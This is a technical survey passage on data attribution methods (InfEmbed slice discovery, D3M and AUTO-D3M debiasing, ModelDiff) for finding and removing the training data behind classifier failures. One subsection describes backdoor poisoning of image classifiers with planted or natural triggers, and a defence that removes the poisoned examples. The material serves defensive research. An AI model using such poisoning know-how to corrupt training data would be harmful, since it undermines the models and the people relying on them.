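The second natural case was AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. A fine-tuned BERT language model classified 93% of 7,600 test articles correctly. With 25 clusters, InfEmbed found nine slices that each had at least ten articles and an accuracy of at most 10%. The model classified 3% of the 452 articles in these slices correctly. One slice had 45 business articles, all of which the model classified as "world", perhaps because they mention countries. Another had 139 articles, nearly all labelled science and technology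 but classified as business. They covered subjects such as Intel's profits, so business is arguably as good a label.

These nine slices contain more than 90% of the model's errors, but a simple table of true and predicted labels might have produced much the same groups. With four categories, there are only 12 ways to confuse one with another, and the two slices described above each consist almost entirely of one kind of confusion. To show that InfEmbed adds something here, one would have to find slices that divide a single kind of confusion by cause.

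### A spurious mark on hand X-rays

The bone-age experiment tests whether InfEmbed can expose a spurious feature and trace it to the training data. Radiologists estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray, and the model had to assign each X-ray to one of five age groups. Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every mid-puberty training image and left all other training images and the test images unchanged. A model can then do well in training by predicting "mid-puberty" whenever the mark is present, but it should fail on mid-puberty test images, which lack the mark.

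This imitates a plausible accident, in which most X-rays of one group come from a single hospital that stamps its images with a tag. *LADDER* (2024) describes a similar problem in practice with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, where classifiers make more errors on patients without a chest tube. The tube is part of the treatment, so a model that relies on it will miss patients who have not yet been treated.

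Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the altered data and ran InfEmbed-Rule on the test images, again searching for slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. They did this three times, with a different mark each time (a tag, a stripe or a blur). Each search returned two slices, and the images in the worse one belonged to the mid-puberty group. In each run, about 80% of that slice's 50 strongest opponents were mid-puberty training images, all of which carried the mark.

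The model fails on the whole mid-puberty class, so listing its accuracy for each age group would have revealed the problem without embeddings. The test set also had only 200 images in five age groups, so a slice of 25 mid-puberty images can't be a small part of its class.

The opponents are more interesting. A model normally fails on a class because examples of other classes pull its predictions away, as the horned vipers did with the sidewinders. Here, the harmful examples had the same label as the images they harmed. The last-layer formula suggests how unusual this is. If two examples have the same true class c, the similarity of their prediction errors is

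(1 − p_c)(1 − p′_c) + Σ p_k p′_k,

where the sum runs over the other classes. This is never negative. The features that enter the last layer of a ResNet aren't negative either, so x · x′ can't be negative. By the simplified formula, a training image could therefore never be an opponent of a test image with the same label. The result must come from the parts the formula leaves out, which are the inverse Hessian and any earlier layers whose gradients the embeddings included. When most of a slice's opponents share its label, we should suspect that the training examples of that class have a feature that the failing ones lack.

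But the experiment can't separate the effect of the mark from that of the class, because every mid-puberty training image had the mark and no other image did. The 80% of opponents that carry the mark are therefore just the opponents from the mid-puberty group. Wang and colleagues also don't report a control run without the mark, which would show how many opponents come from that group anyway. Neighbouring age groups are hard to tell apart, so some unusual mid-puberty images might do harm even without the mark. A better design would mark only half of the mid-puberty training images. If the opponents then came mostly from the marked half, the mark would be the likely reason. Retraining without the opponents would test their effect directly.

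### Missing failures and unnamed features

One of the two limits Wang and colleagues name is that the test data must contain the kind of error we are looking for. If the bone-age test images had come from the same hospital as the marked training images, they would have had the mark too, accuracy would have been high, and InfEmbed would have found nothing. This usually happens when a developer splits one dataset into training and test sets, and it hides the spurious features that cause errors after deployment.

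Chen and colleagues have a multimodal language model list attributes of the images, such as an object's pose or the lighting, and then search for combinations of attributes with low accuracy. Because these combinations are described in words from the start, the method can also predict which ones missing from the test data are likely to cause errors. Classifiers' performance dropped by as much as 64.6% on some of these predicted combinations. Unlike InfEmbed, this approach needs a list of attributes and can find only failures that fit it, so it would miss errors caused by an invisible scanner pattern.

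The second limit is that a person must still work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors. A bright tag on an X-ray is easy to spot when 40 of 50 opponents have it, but a slight blur is harder to spot, and many features are harder still. In a small experiment with a model trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other cases in chest X-rays, Wang and colleagues noted that a layperson may not see how the clusters differ, and used the dataset's labels for other diseases to describe the clusters.

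The obvious name for a group of errors can also be wrong. Konforti and colleagues examined a group of land birds that a Waterbirds model took for water birds, and their method traced the errors to a mistake about size. The model had wrongly judged the birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The water in the background, the obvious suspect in this dataset, did not decide the outcome alone, because the model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. The method requires a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then derives the class from them, as well as training data labeled for each concept, which few projects have.

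An option that takes less work is to ask people about a small number of well-chosen examples. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments by having an annotator say whether a comment belongs to a given slice. They asked about the comments on which the slice classifier was least certain, and reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice labels. InfEmbed's clusters could supply the first candidate slices for this method, and the annotator could then correct their boundaries.

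Opponents may also have more than one kind of fault. A training image can do harm because its label is wrong, the image itself is faulty, or it leads the model to learn a spurious feature, and each fault needs a different repair. *DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses influence vectors to debug training sets that contain all three.

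## Removing the training data behind a spurious feature without group labels

Once we know which training examples harm a group of predictions, we can delete them and retrain. *Better than Balancing* outlined this idea in 2023. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), developed it into a method for classifiers that rely on a spurious feature. One version of the method needs a validation set with labels for the groups the classifier might fail on. The other replaces those labels with the leading principal component of the attribution matrix.

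### Worst-group accuracy

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images, but it would misclassify every water bird over land and every land bird over water.

We can expose this failure by dividing the test examples into groups, usually one for each combination of a class and a value of the spurious feature, and computing the accuracy in each. The lowest of these is the worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for the background classifier. Its average accuracy is high only because the two failing groups contain just 5% of the images.

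Ordinary training does not go that far, but it leans the same way. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a standard classifier on Waterbirds that had 98% average accuracy and 81% worst-group accuracy. For a simplified network, they also prove that training picks up the spurious feature faster than the real one at first if

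β_s(2q − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and q is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At q = 0.95, the background has to be only about 11% stronger than the bird.

### One score per training example

D3M starts from an attribution vector for every validation example. Jain and colleagues compute these vectors with TRAK, the gradient-based substitute for datamodels, using 100 networks. The method then has three steps.

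1. For each group g, average the attribution vectors of its validation examples. Entry i of the average, τ(g)_i, estimates how much training example i raises or lowers the group's margin.
2. Combine the groups into one score per training example, with more weight on groups where the original model's loss ℓ_g is high: A_i = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)_i / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g).
3. Remove every training example with a negative A_i and train a new model on the rest.

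Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5, so their weights in the score are 0.21 and 0.79. A training photograph that raises the first group's margin by 0.03 and lowers the second's by 0.02 has a score of −0.009, so D3M removes it. If the photograph lowered the second group's margin by only 0.005, its score would be positive and D3M would keep it. Slice opponents differ mainly in that they count only the harm to one slice.

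The exponent could include a factor β that multiplies the losses. All groups count equally at β = 0, and only the worst group counts when β is very large, which is risky if the model does badly on several. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 and did not tune it. At this mild setting, losses of 0.1 and 0.6 give weights of 0.38 and 0.62, so D3M optimises something close to the plain average over groups.

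The cut-off at zero follows from the linear datamodel, which predicts the weighted margin after training on a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. Removing every example with a negative score makes that sum as large as possible. But the scores are noisy, and an example with no real effect is about as likely to get a slightly negative score as a positive one. This may be why the rule removed somewhat more images than was best when Jain and colleagues varied the number removed.

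### A principal component in place of group labels

Without group labels, the problem has no general solution because, as Jain and colleagues point out, we can always put a classifier's mistakes into one group, which makes its worst-group accuracy zero. They therefore assume that the groups that matter are "data-isolated", meaning that predictions on them depend on different training examples than predictions on other examples do.

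AUTO-D3M, the variant of D3M that needs no group labels, finds the first principal component of the attribution vectors for one class's validation examples and splits those examples into two groups by their scores on it. The threshold puts 35% of the examples in the group with lower performance. D3M then treats the two as labelled groups.

This works only if the spurious feature is the main source of variation in how examples of the class depend on the training data. Suppose that the vectors within a class differ in two unrelated ways. A change of background shifts the vector by a, and a change of pose shifts it by b, which is orthogonal to a. If a share q of the images has the unusual background and a share r has the less common pose, the first component follows the background only if

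q(1 − q)‖a‖² > r(1 − r)‖b‖².

With 5% of the images on the unusual background and an even split of poses, *a* has to be at least 2.3 times as long as *b*. A failing group is harder to find the rarer it is, and models tend to fail on rare groups. A validation set with more examples of the failing group helps. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 examples of the worst group, while the training set has 56.

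The 35% threshold causes a related problem. If the failing group is 5% of a class, it can make up at most a seventh of the lower-performing part, so the average attribution vector of that part will mostly reflect ordinary images.

### Results on four datasets

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. In CelebA-Age, the model predicts whether a person is young, and young women and old men are overrepresented. In CelebA-Blond, it predicts whether a person has blond hair, and 94% of the blond people are women. They also used Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the contradictions often contain negation words.

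The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. JTT trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced validation data. RWG balances the groups by resampling, and SUBG does so by discarding data. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
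| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| RWG | Both sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| SUBG | Both sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO | Both sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

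D3M outperformed the other methods that use validation labels on every dataset except Waterbirds, where DFR had the advantage of training directly on a validation set that is rich in the worst group. AUTO-D3M improved on ordinary training by 8 to 38 points. Its MultiNLI result was not fully automatic, because Jain and colleagues looked through the components and picked the one that separated examples with negation from those without it. The leading component may well have captured something else.

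The paper reports the number of removed examples only for CelebA-Age, which has 40,000 images in the majority groups and 10,000 in the minority groups. Balancing the groups would mean discarding 30,000 images. The paper reports that D3M needed to remove about 10,000, but also that it removes 2.4 times fewer than balancing, which would be 12,500. Either figure is at least a fifth of the training set. The choice of images matters, because removing the same number at random, from the whole set or from the majority groups, helped less.

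These images came disproportionately from certain subsets of the majority groups. People labelled young with gray hair, and people labelled old with stubble or bushy eyebrows, had some of the most negative average scores. Excluding five such categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, more than half of D3M's gain. Jain and colleagues found many labelling errors in these categories. Their one example is platinum blond hair labelled as gray, but the age classifier isn't trained on hair-color labels, so this error does not explain why those images do harm. D3M removes any examples that hurt the weak groups, including those with the wrong age label, so some of the removed data may be unrelated to the spurious feature.

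Worst-group accuracy is also hard to compare between papers. For Waterbirds, Jain and colleagues report 57.9% with ordinary training of a ResNet-18. Fazla and Hashemi report 81.2% with ordinary class-balanced training, which is about what AUTO-D3M achieved. GroupDRO has 72.5% in the D3M paper but 91.4% in the figures Fazla and Hashemi quote. The D3M results are therefore good evidence that D3M improves on the same network trained on all the data, but much weaker evidence that it beats competing methods.

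### Biases in ImageNet

ImageNet has no group labels, so Jain and colleagues used it to look for unknown biases. They computed the first component for seven classes and looked at the images at each extreme. In four classes, the component separated tench (a fish) with and without a person, cooked and uncooked cauliflower, strawberries on and off a plate, and red wolves by coat colour. The conference version, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, also lists snorkels that are or aren't underwater, howler monkeys that are or aren't far away in a tree, and dog sleds with only the dogs visible.

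They then retrained with AUTO-D3M, and with D3M after sorting the validation images into groups by hand. The worst-group accuracies for the first four classes, in percent, were measured on about 50 hand-sorted test images per class.

| Class | Ordinary training | AUTO-D3M | D3M with hand-sorted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Tench | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
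| Strawberry | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Sorting images by the component worked almost as well as sorting them by hand for cauliflowers and strawberries, but it missed much of the possible improvement for red wolves and tench. The cut-off at zero also removed too many images in this experiment because the scores were based only on the target class, so Jain and colleagues had to use held-out data to search for the best number to remove.

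Spurious features may not have caused all of these errors. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, note that with many classes, worst-group accuracy can also be low because the model has not learned the real features well. They instead count how often an image containing another class's spurious feature is mistaken for that class. Such a count would show whether strawberries off a plate are mistaken for things that usually appear off a plate or are just hard to recognise.

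### The cost to other examples

The D3M paper also reports balanced accuracy, the plain average over all groups. For tasks with four groups, this lets us calculate the average accuracy of the three groups other than the worst. On CelebA-Age, this average fell from 85.1% with ordinary training to 82.9% with D3M and 81.4% with AUTO-D3M. On CelebA-Blond, it fell from 94.8% to 91.4% with D3M and 93.4% with AUTO-D3M, while on Waterbirds it rose slightly. Balanced accuracy still improved on all three tasks, because on the two CelebA tasks worst-group accuracy rose by more than the other three groups' combined loss.

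On ImageNet, overall accuracy fell by at most 0.27 percentage points, which is 135 of the 50,000 test images. The class that D3M was trying to fix has only 50 test images. Some of the drop may be variation between training runs. Anyone repairing many classes this way would have to check whether the losses add up.

### When the leading component is something else

Coat colour in red wolves and rawness in cauliflower distinguish legitimate subclasses, whereas the person holding a tench is a spurious feature. Raising accuracy on the weaker subclass may be welcome, but AUTO-D3M does it by deleting images that could be good examples of the other subclass.

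AUTO-D3M also returns a component and a lower-performing 35% for a class with no spurious feature. A run on unbiased data would show how often this leads to needless deletions. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) includes such a control for a different method, which gives a bias score to concepts found in a model. In models trained on coloured digits, concepts that scored above 0.7 usually matched the planted colour bias, and no concept scored above 0.7 in models trained without that bias.

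A class can also have several spurious features, but AUTO-D3M makes only one split. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, used three versions of UrbanCars, a set of car images. After training on a random 40% of the data, worst-group accuracy was 45% when the background was spurious, 52% when an accompanying object was, and 17% when several features were. Even balancing the groups with full labels raised the last figure only to 50%. One could also apply AUTO-D3M to later components, but would have to choose which ones, as with MultiNLI. Le et al. (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, leave the data unchanged and extract a part of the trained network that does not use the spurious features. They report that this works for several features at once.

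A spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when few training examples contain it. Mulchandani and Kim trained a gender classifier on photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and its accuracy on women with glasses dropped sharply. Methods that detect spurious features by how easily the network learns each image failed to identify the men with glasses, even when half of the men wore them. Attribution might do better, but only if the validation set contains women with glasses.

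The same paper supports D3M's premise that a few examples can cause most of the harm. When Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through each of the 100 hardest CIFAR-10 images of a class, the network came to rely heavily on the line, but it hardly did so when they used the 100 easiest images instead.

### Planted, spurious and genuine features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) explains why no method can avoid such assumptions. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, for example a red square, to a small share of the training images and gives them all one label, say "dog". The trained model then classifies any image with the square as "dog". The usual defence is to look for outliers among the training images.

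But the pattern can be natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the model towards "cat". An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model predict "deer".

If photographers had happened to take many pictures of cats in hats, the training set could be identical to the attacker's, and an algorithm that sees only the data would have to give the same answer for both. Such an algorithm also can't distinguish spurious features from genuine ones, because whiskers and hats can predict "cat" equally well, and telling which feature is genuine requires knowing what "cat" means.

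Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the planted feature is the strongest one in the data. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with a feature when k training examples have it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more such example. Datamodels can estimate this strength for any candidate set of training images. The estimate is the average weight on the set's images minus the average weight on all other images, computed for targets in the set. The method searches for sets with high estimated strength and removes the 10% of images that appear in them most often.

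Tests of the defence on CIFAR-10 covered eight attacks, using 100,000 networks for each. Accuracy on images with the planted pattern was 11% to 76% without the defence and 83% to 85% with it. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the training images were poisoned. A random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimates ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With random subsets of 30% of the data, they did so 99% of the time. The plane on a blue sky is an example of the same problem. It should worry users of D3M, because the features D3M targets are often present in 95% of a class.

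### Reweighting and other alternatives since 2024

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, reweight training examples instead of removing them. They train a network on 90% of the data and freeze all but its last layer. They then repeatedly retrain that layer on the other 10%, using influence functions to shift weight towards examples that help the worst-performing groups. Because they retrain only the last layer and penalize large parameters, the loss is strictly convex, so the assumptions behind influence functions hold.

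This method needs group labels for the validation data, as D3M does. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds (D3M had 87.2%), 87.0% on blond hair (90.0%) and 78.5% on MultiNLI (76.0%). Neither method is clearly ahead, especially as ordinary training already reached 74.9% on Waterbirds in this paper. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that mean accuracy falls, but their method is robust to bad labels. When they flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the 10%, the results hardly worsened, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples in Waterbirds ended up with weights near zero.

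Fazla and Hashemi's method needs neither group labels nor attributions. They train one network to favour easy examples, so it learns mainly the spurious feature, and a second to learn what the first missed. The two networks' losses show how hard each image's spurious and real features are to learn, and the method uses them to choose 10% of the training set. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 81% to 92%, while average accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Neither their main comparisons nor those of Qiao and colleagues include D3M, so we don't know whether attribution finds better examples to remove than these signals, which take less compute.

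Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing methods for shrinking training sets can produce highly biased classifiers. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only the 40% of Waterbirds images that were easiest to learn, worst-group accuracy was 30%, compared with 58% for a random 40%. They also found that training sets with the same balance of groups can give very different results, and that picking the hardest examples in each group was often worse than picking at random. An even mix of groups after removal therefore doesn't show that the repair worked, so the retrained model still has to be tested on each group.

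## Comparing two learning algorithms with ModelDiff, step by step

ModelDiff compares two learning algorithms trained on the same data to find which features one uses and the other ignores. Comparing accuracy does not identify these features. Shah and colleagues mention ImageNet classifiers whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other but which differed significantly in how much they relied on shape, and language models with the same loss that performed differently on new tasks.

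### Distinguishing input changes

Shah and colleagues aim to find a change to the inputs that shifts the predictions of models trained with one algorithm but not those trained with the other. One candidate is adding an orange tint to every photograph. Looking for input changes lets them avoid defining "feature", which is hard to do precisely.

Write A₁ and A₂ for the two algorithms, and L₁(x, y) for the score that a model trained with A₁ gives to label y on input x, such as the margin of y over the other classes. An input change F is (ε, δ)-distinguishing for A₁ with respect to A₂ if, for some label y_c,

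E[L₁(F(x), y_c) − L₁(x, y_c)] ≥ ε and |E[L₂(F(x), y_c) − L₂(x, y_c)]| ≤ δ,

with ε large and δ small. In words, F makes models trained with A₁ favour the label y_c considerably more on average, and hardly affects models trained with A₂. Suppose the score is the predicted probability, and the orange tint raises the probability of "cat" by 0.12 for A₁ and by 0.01 for A₂. The tint is then (0.1, 0.02)-distinguishing. (The paper calls L a loss, but a true loss falls as a model favours a label, so the sign would have to change.)

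We average over inputs and over the randomness in training, so the definition applies to the algorithms rather than to two particular networks. The label y_c is the same for every input, so the tint has to push photographs of trucks and frogs towards "cat" too. The definition is also one-sided, so we swap the algorithms and search again to find features that only A₂ uses.

However, an average can hide an effect. If the tint raised A₂'s score for "cat" by 0.2 on half the photographs and lowered it by 0.2 on the rest, the average would be zero and the tint would satisfy the second condition, even though A₂ responds to it. Plotting the effect on each image would reveal this.

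### Why adversarial and meaningless changes do not count

For any two different algorithms, one could craft an adversarial change, too small for people to see, that shifts A₁'s predictions but not A₂'s. One could also distort the photographs until they are unlike any real image and the two sets of models happen to disagree on them. Both changes would satisfy the definition, but they would tell us almost nothing about what the models learned from ordinary photographs.

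Shah and colleagues therefore look for informative changes, which capture a feature that occurs naturally in the data and means something to people. The formula includes neither requirement, and a person has to judge whether a change meets them. There are far too many possible changes for a person to check them all, so a direct search isn't possible.

ModelDiff searches the training data for differences between two algorithms. If the algorithms use different features, their predictions should depend on different training examples. For example, when classifying a cat in an unusual pose, a texture-biased model should rely on training images with similar fur, while a shape-biased model should rely on images with a similar pose. Every training direction is a combination of real training images, so any feature those images share is at least present in the data.

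### The procedure

1. Train a pool of models with each algorithm on random subsets of the same training set, and estimate two datamodel embeddings for every test example, one per algorithm.
2. Divide each embedding by its length.
3. For each test example, subtract from A₁'s embedding its projection on A₂'s. What remains is the residual datamodel.
4. Run principal component analysis on the residual datamodels of all the test examples. Each leading component is a candidate training direction that influences A₁ more than A₂.
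5. Check each direction by comparing how much of the variation it explains in A₁'s embeddings and in A₂'s.
6. Collect the test examples whose residual datamodels align best with the direction. Shah and colleagues call them a distinguishing subpopulation.
7. Look for a feature that these examples share.
8. Build an input change that adds the feature, and measure its effect on models trained with each algorithm.

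With normalised embeddings θ₁ and θ₂, the third step is

θ₁∖₂ = θ₁ − (θ₁ · θ₂) θ₂.

The result is orthogonal to θ₂, and its squared length is 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)². The result is zero if the two embeddings point in the same direction and equals θ₁ if they are orthogonal.

The estimation in the first step takes nearly all the compute. It covers many test examples at once, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* aims to reduce the compute needed in that case.

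### Naming the feature

The test examples that align with a component mostly belong to one class, so Shah and colleagues compared them with random images of that class. If we compared spider images with images of all kinds of animals, we would mostly notice that they showed spiders. By comparing them with other spider images, we can notice that these spiders sit in webs.

A second tool goes back to the training images. For a subpopulation P and a training example k, we add up the sizes of the weights under each algorithm and take the difference:

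Σ_{x∈P} |θ₁,ₓₖ| − Σ_{x∈P} |θ₂,ₓₖ|.

Shah and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference and call it the training example's relative influence. Keeping the sign is more informative because it shows whether the example matters more to A₁ (positive) or A₂ (negative).

For photographs, they also partly automated the naming with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They measured how similar each of roughly 20,000 common English words was to the subpopulation's images and to those in the whole dataset. The words with the largest difference between the two similarities were candidate names. For one subpopulation of birds, these included "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur".

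The leading component is not always the one that people can interpret. Shah and colleagues built input changes for six components. Only one ranked first, and the others ranked between second and fifth.

### Building and measuring the input change

Shah and colleagues either pasted a small patch into each image or blended a pattern into the whole image. To test for human faces, they cropped about 300 faces from ImageNet photographs and pasted them into the background, so they would not cover the bird the model had to classify. To test for spider webs, they blended a random piece of a fixed grey web pattern into every image. They then measured the change in the predicted probability of the chosen label, averaged over all test images and over 500 models per algorithm.

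They repeated this at several sizes or opacities. If only A₁ uses the feature, its response should grow with the strength of the change while A₂'s stays small. But a very strong change hides the original image and could affect both algorithms for reasons unrelated to the feature.

This last step does not rely on the datamodels. A poorly estimated embedding could lead us to test the wrong feature, but an input change that shifts A₁'s predictions and not A₂'s satisfies the definition however we found it. The change may still be meaningless, though. A bright yellow square with sharp edges rarely occurs in photographs of birds, and A₁ might respond to the edges instead of the colour. Pasting in a blue square of the same size would help show which one A₁ responds to.

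The same procedure works for text. Chamdal (2024), in *Comparing Parameter Efficient Finetuning Techniques (PEFT) using Datamodels*, used ModelDiff to choose data changes for comparing three methods that fine-tune a language model by training only a small number of parameters. The changes affected the methods to very different degrees. BitFit's performance varied most, while LoRA and (IA)³ were more resilient.

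### An example with three training images

Suppose the training set has three images, and one test example has the normalised embeddings θ₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) for algorithm A₁ and θ₂ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) for A₂. Both algorithms rely on image 1, but only A₁ relies on image 2 and only A₂ relies on image 3. The dot product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the projection of θ₁ on θ₂ is 0.64 × θ₂.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
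|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| θ₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Projection of θ₁ on θ₂ | 0.512 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Residual datamodel | 0.288 | 0.6 | −0.384 |
| Difference in weight size | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The squared length of the residual is 0.083 + 0.36 + 0.147 = 0.590, which matches 1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.590. So about 59% of the squared length of A₁'s embedding lies outside the direction of A₂'s embedding.

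The coordinate of −0.384 for image 3 comes entirely from subtracting part of θ₂. A₁ gives that image a weight of 0, so the negative number does not mean that image 3 lowers A₁'s margin. Similarly, image 1 has a coordinate of 0.288 even though both algorithms give it exactly the same weight. The coordinates of a residual datamodel are therefore not attribution weights.

The residual can be read as a direction in which to reweight the training data. If we give more weight to images 1 and 2 and less to image 3, in proportion to these coordinates, A₂'s predicted output gains 0.8 × 0.288 = 0.23 from image 1 and loses 0.6 × 0.384 = 0.23 from image 3, so the negative coordinate cancels the effect on A₂. A₁'s predicted output rises by 0.8 × 0.288 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.59.

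Subtracting A₂'s embedding from A₁'s gives (0, 0.6, −0.6), which is easier to read, but both algorithms respond to that direction. Reweighting along it would raise A₁'s output by 0.36 and lower A₂'s by the same amount. It makes sense to use the residuals to find directions and then return to the original weights, as in the last row of the table, to see which training images each algorithm uses.

The misleading coordinates can even be the largest in a component. Suppose 100 test examples follow the same pattern, except that A₁ uses a different second image for each one. If we run PCA on their residuals without centring them, the first component has coordinates of about 0.6 on image 1 and −0.8 on image 3, and tiny ones on the other images. A₁ never uses image 3, so it would be wrong to name A₁'s feature after that image.

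### What the explained-variance gap measures

Let Θ₁ and Θ₂ be the attribution matrices of the two algorithms, with one row per test example. For a training direction u of length 1, the explained-variance gap is

Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖².

Each term is the sum of (θ · u)² over the test examples, using uncentred embeddings. Shah and colleagues relate this gap to the effect of changing the training data.

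In the baseline, each training example enters a random subset with probability 1/2. Tilting the sampling along u changes example i's probability to (1 + uᵢ)/2. An output's sensitivity to u is the square of the resulting change in its expected value. The proposition is that, if the linear datamodels are exact, Δ(u) equals A₁'s total sensitivity over the test set minus A₂'s.

The proof takes a few lines. With an exact linear datamodel, the output for a test example is a constant plus the sum of the weights of the included examples. The tilt raises the probability of including example i by uᵢ/2, so the expected output changes by

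Σᵢ θᵢ uᵢ/2 = (θ · u)/2.

Its square is (θ · u)²/4. Adding this up over the test examples gives ‖Θ₁u‖²/4 for A₁ and ‖Θ₂u‖²/4 for A₂, so the difference in sensitivity is Δ(u)/4.

The published proposition leaves out the factor of 4. This changes nothing in practice, because the factor is the same for both algorithms and every direction, so it doesn't change the sign of the gap or the ranking of directions. The published equality would hold if the tilted probability were 1/2 + uᵢ and no coordinate of u exceeded 1/2 in absolute value.

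In the three-image example, the residual scaled to length 1 is (0.375, 0.781, −0.500). The tilt changes the three images' chances of inclusion from 50% each to 69%, 89% and 25%. A₁'s expected output rises by 0.384 and A₂'s does not change. The difference in sensitivity is 0.384² = 0.148, a quarter of the 0.590 gap.

The gap Δ(u) is a difference between sums of squares, so it does not depend on whether each margin rises or falls. A direction that raises half of A₁'s margins by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 counts the same as one that raises them all by 1. A large gap therefore means that A₁ responds strongly, but not that its margins all rise or all fall. The paper's informal version of the proposition is a little too strong, because it describes Δ(u) as how much more A₁'s outputs change than A₂'s, on average over the test examples.

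Ilyas and Engstrom describe a learning algorithm as a function from a vector of importance weights, one per training example, to a trained model. This suggests a version of the result that needs no random subsets. If example i has weight 1 + t·uᵢ in the training loss, for a small number t, the output changes at the rate τ · u as t moves away from 0, where τ is the metagradient. If the rows of the matrices are metagradients, the gap is exactly the difference between the summed squares of these rates. This version has no factor of 4 and doesn't assume that datamodels are linear, but it covers only small changes in weight and requires training in which these rates exist and are meaningful.

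### Checking a direction and finding the best one

The proposition justifies the fifth step of the procedure. For any direction u, we can compute Δ(u) to learn whether A₁'s predictions respond to u more than A₂'s do. But the proof does not depend on u coming from residual datamodels and would also hold for a random direction, so it cannot show that PCA on the residuals finds the directions with the largest gaps.

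To maximise the gap, we can write it as

Δ(u) = uᵀ(Θ₁ᵀΘ₁ − Θ₂ᵀΘ₂)u.

Among vectors of length 1, the top eigenvector of the matrix in brackets gives the maximum. For CIFAR-10, this matrix has 50,000 rows and columns, but Arnoldi iteration can find the eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by Θ₁ and Θ₂.

The top eigenvector differs from the residual direction even with a single test example. In the three-image example, the top eigenvector is about (0.62, 0.73, −0.27) and has a gap of 0.768, compared with 0.590 for the residual. In general, if the two embeddings have cosine similarity c, the gap is √(1 − c²) for the top eigenvector and 1 − c² for the residual.

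A larger gap does not always give a better comparison. Along the top eigenvector, the squared responses are 0.884 for A₁ and 0.116 for A₂, so A₂ responds somewhat too. If the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99, the squared responses would be 0.57 and 0.43, so the direction would hardly be specific to A₁. For a single test example, the residual is the direction A₁ responds to most strongly among those that don't affect A₂, which is closer to the goal of the (ε, δ) definition.

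That guarantee no longer holds with many test examples, because each residual is orthogonal to A₂'s embedding of the same example but not necessarily to A₂'s embeddings of other examples. In the following case, there are four training images, and each prediction depends on just one of them.

| Number of test examples | Image that A₁ relies on | Image that A₂ relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Image 1 | Image 2 |
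| 4 | Image 2 | Image 1 |
| 3 | Image 3 | Image 4 |

The two embeddings of each example are orthogonal, so the residual is A₁'s embedding. PCA puts images 1 and 2 first because eight of the residuals lie along them. But each algorithm uses image 1 for four test examples and image 2 for another four, so the gap is zero for every direction that combines these two images. The direction of image 3 alone has the largest gap, 3, but PCA ranks it lower.

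Computing the gap would catch the mistake. But a gap of zero does not prove that the algorithms behave alike. They rely on different images for each of the first eight test examples, but the gap adds up responses over the whole test set, so opposite differences can cancel.

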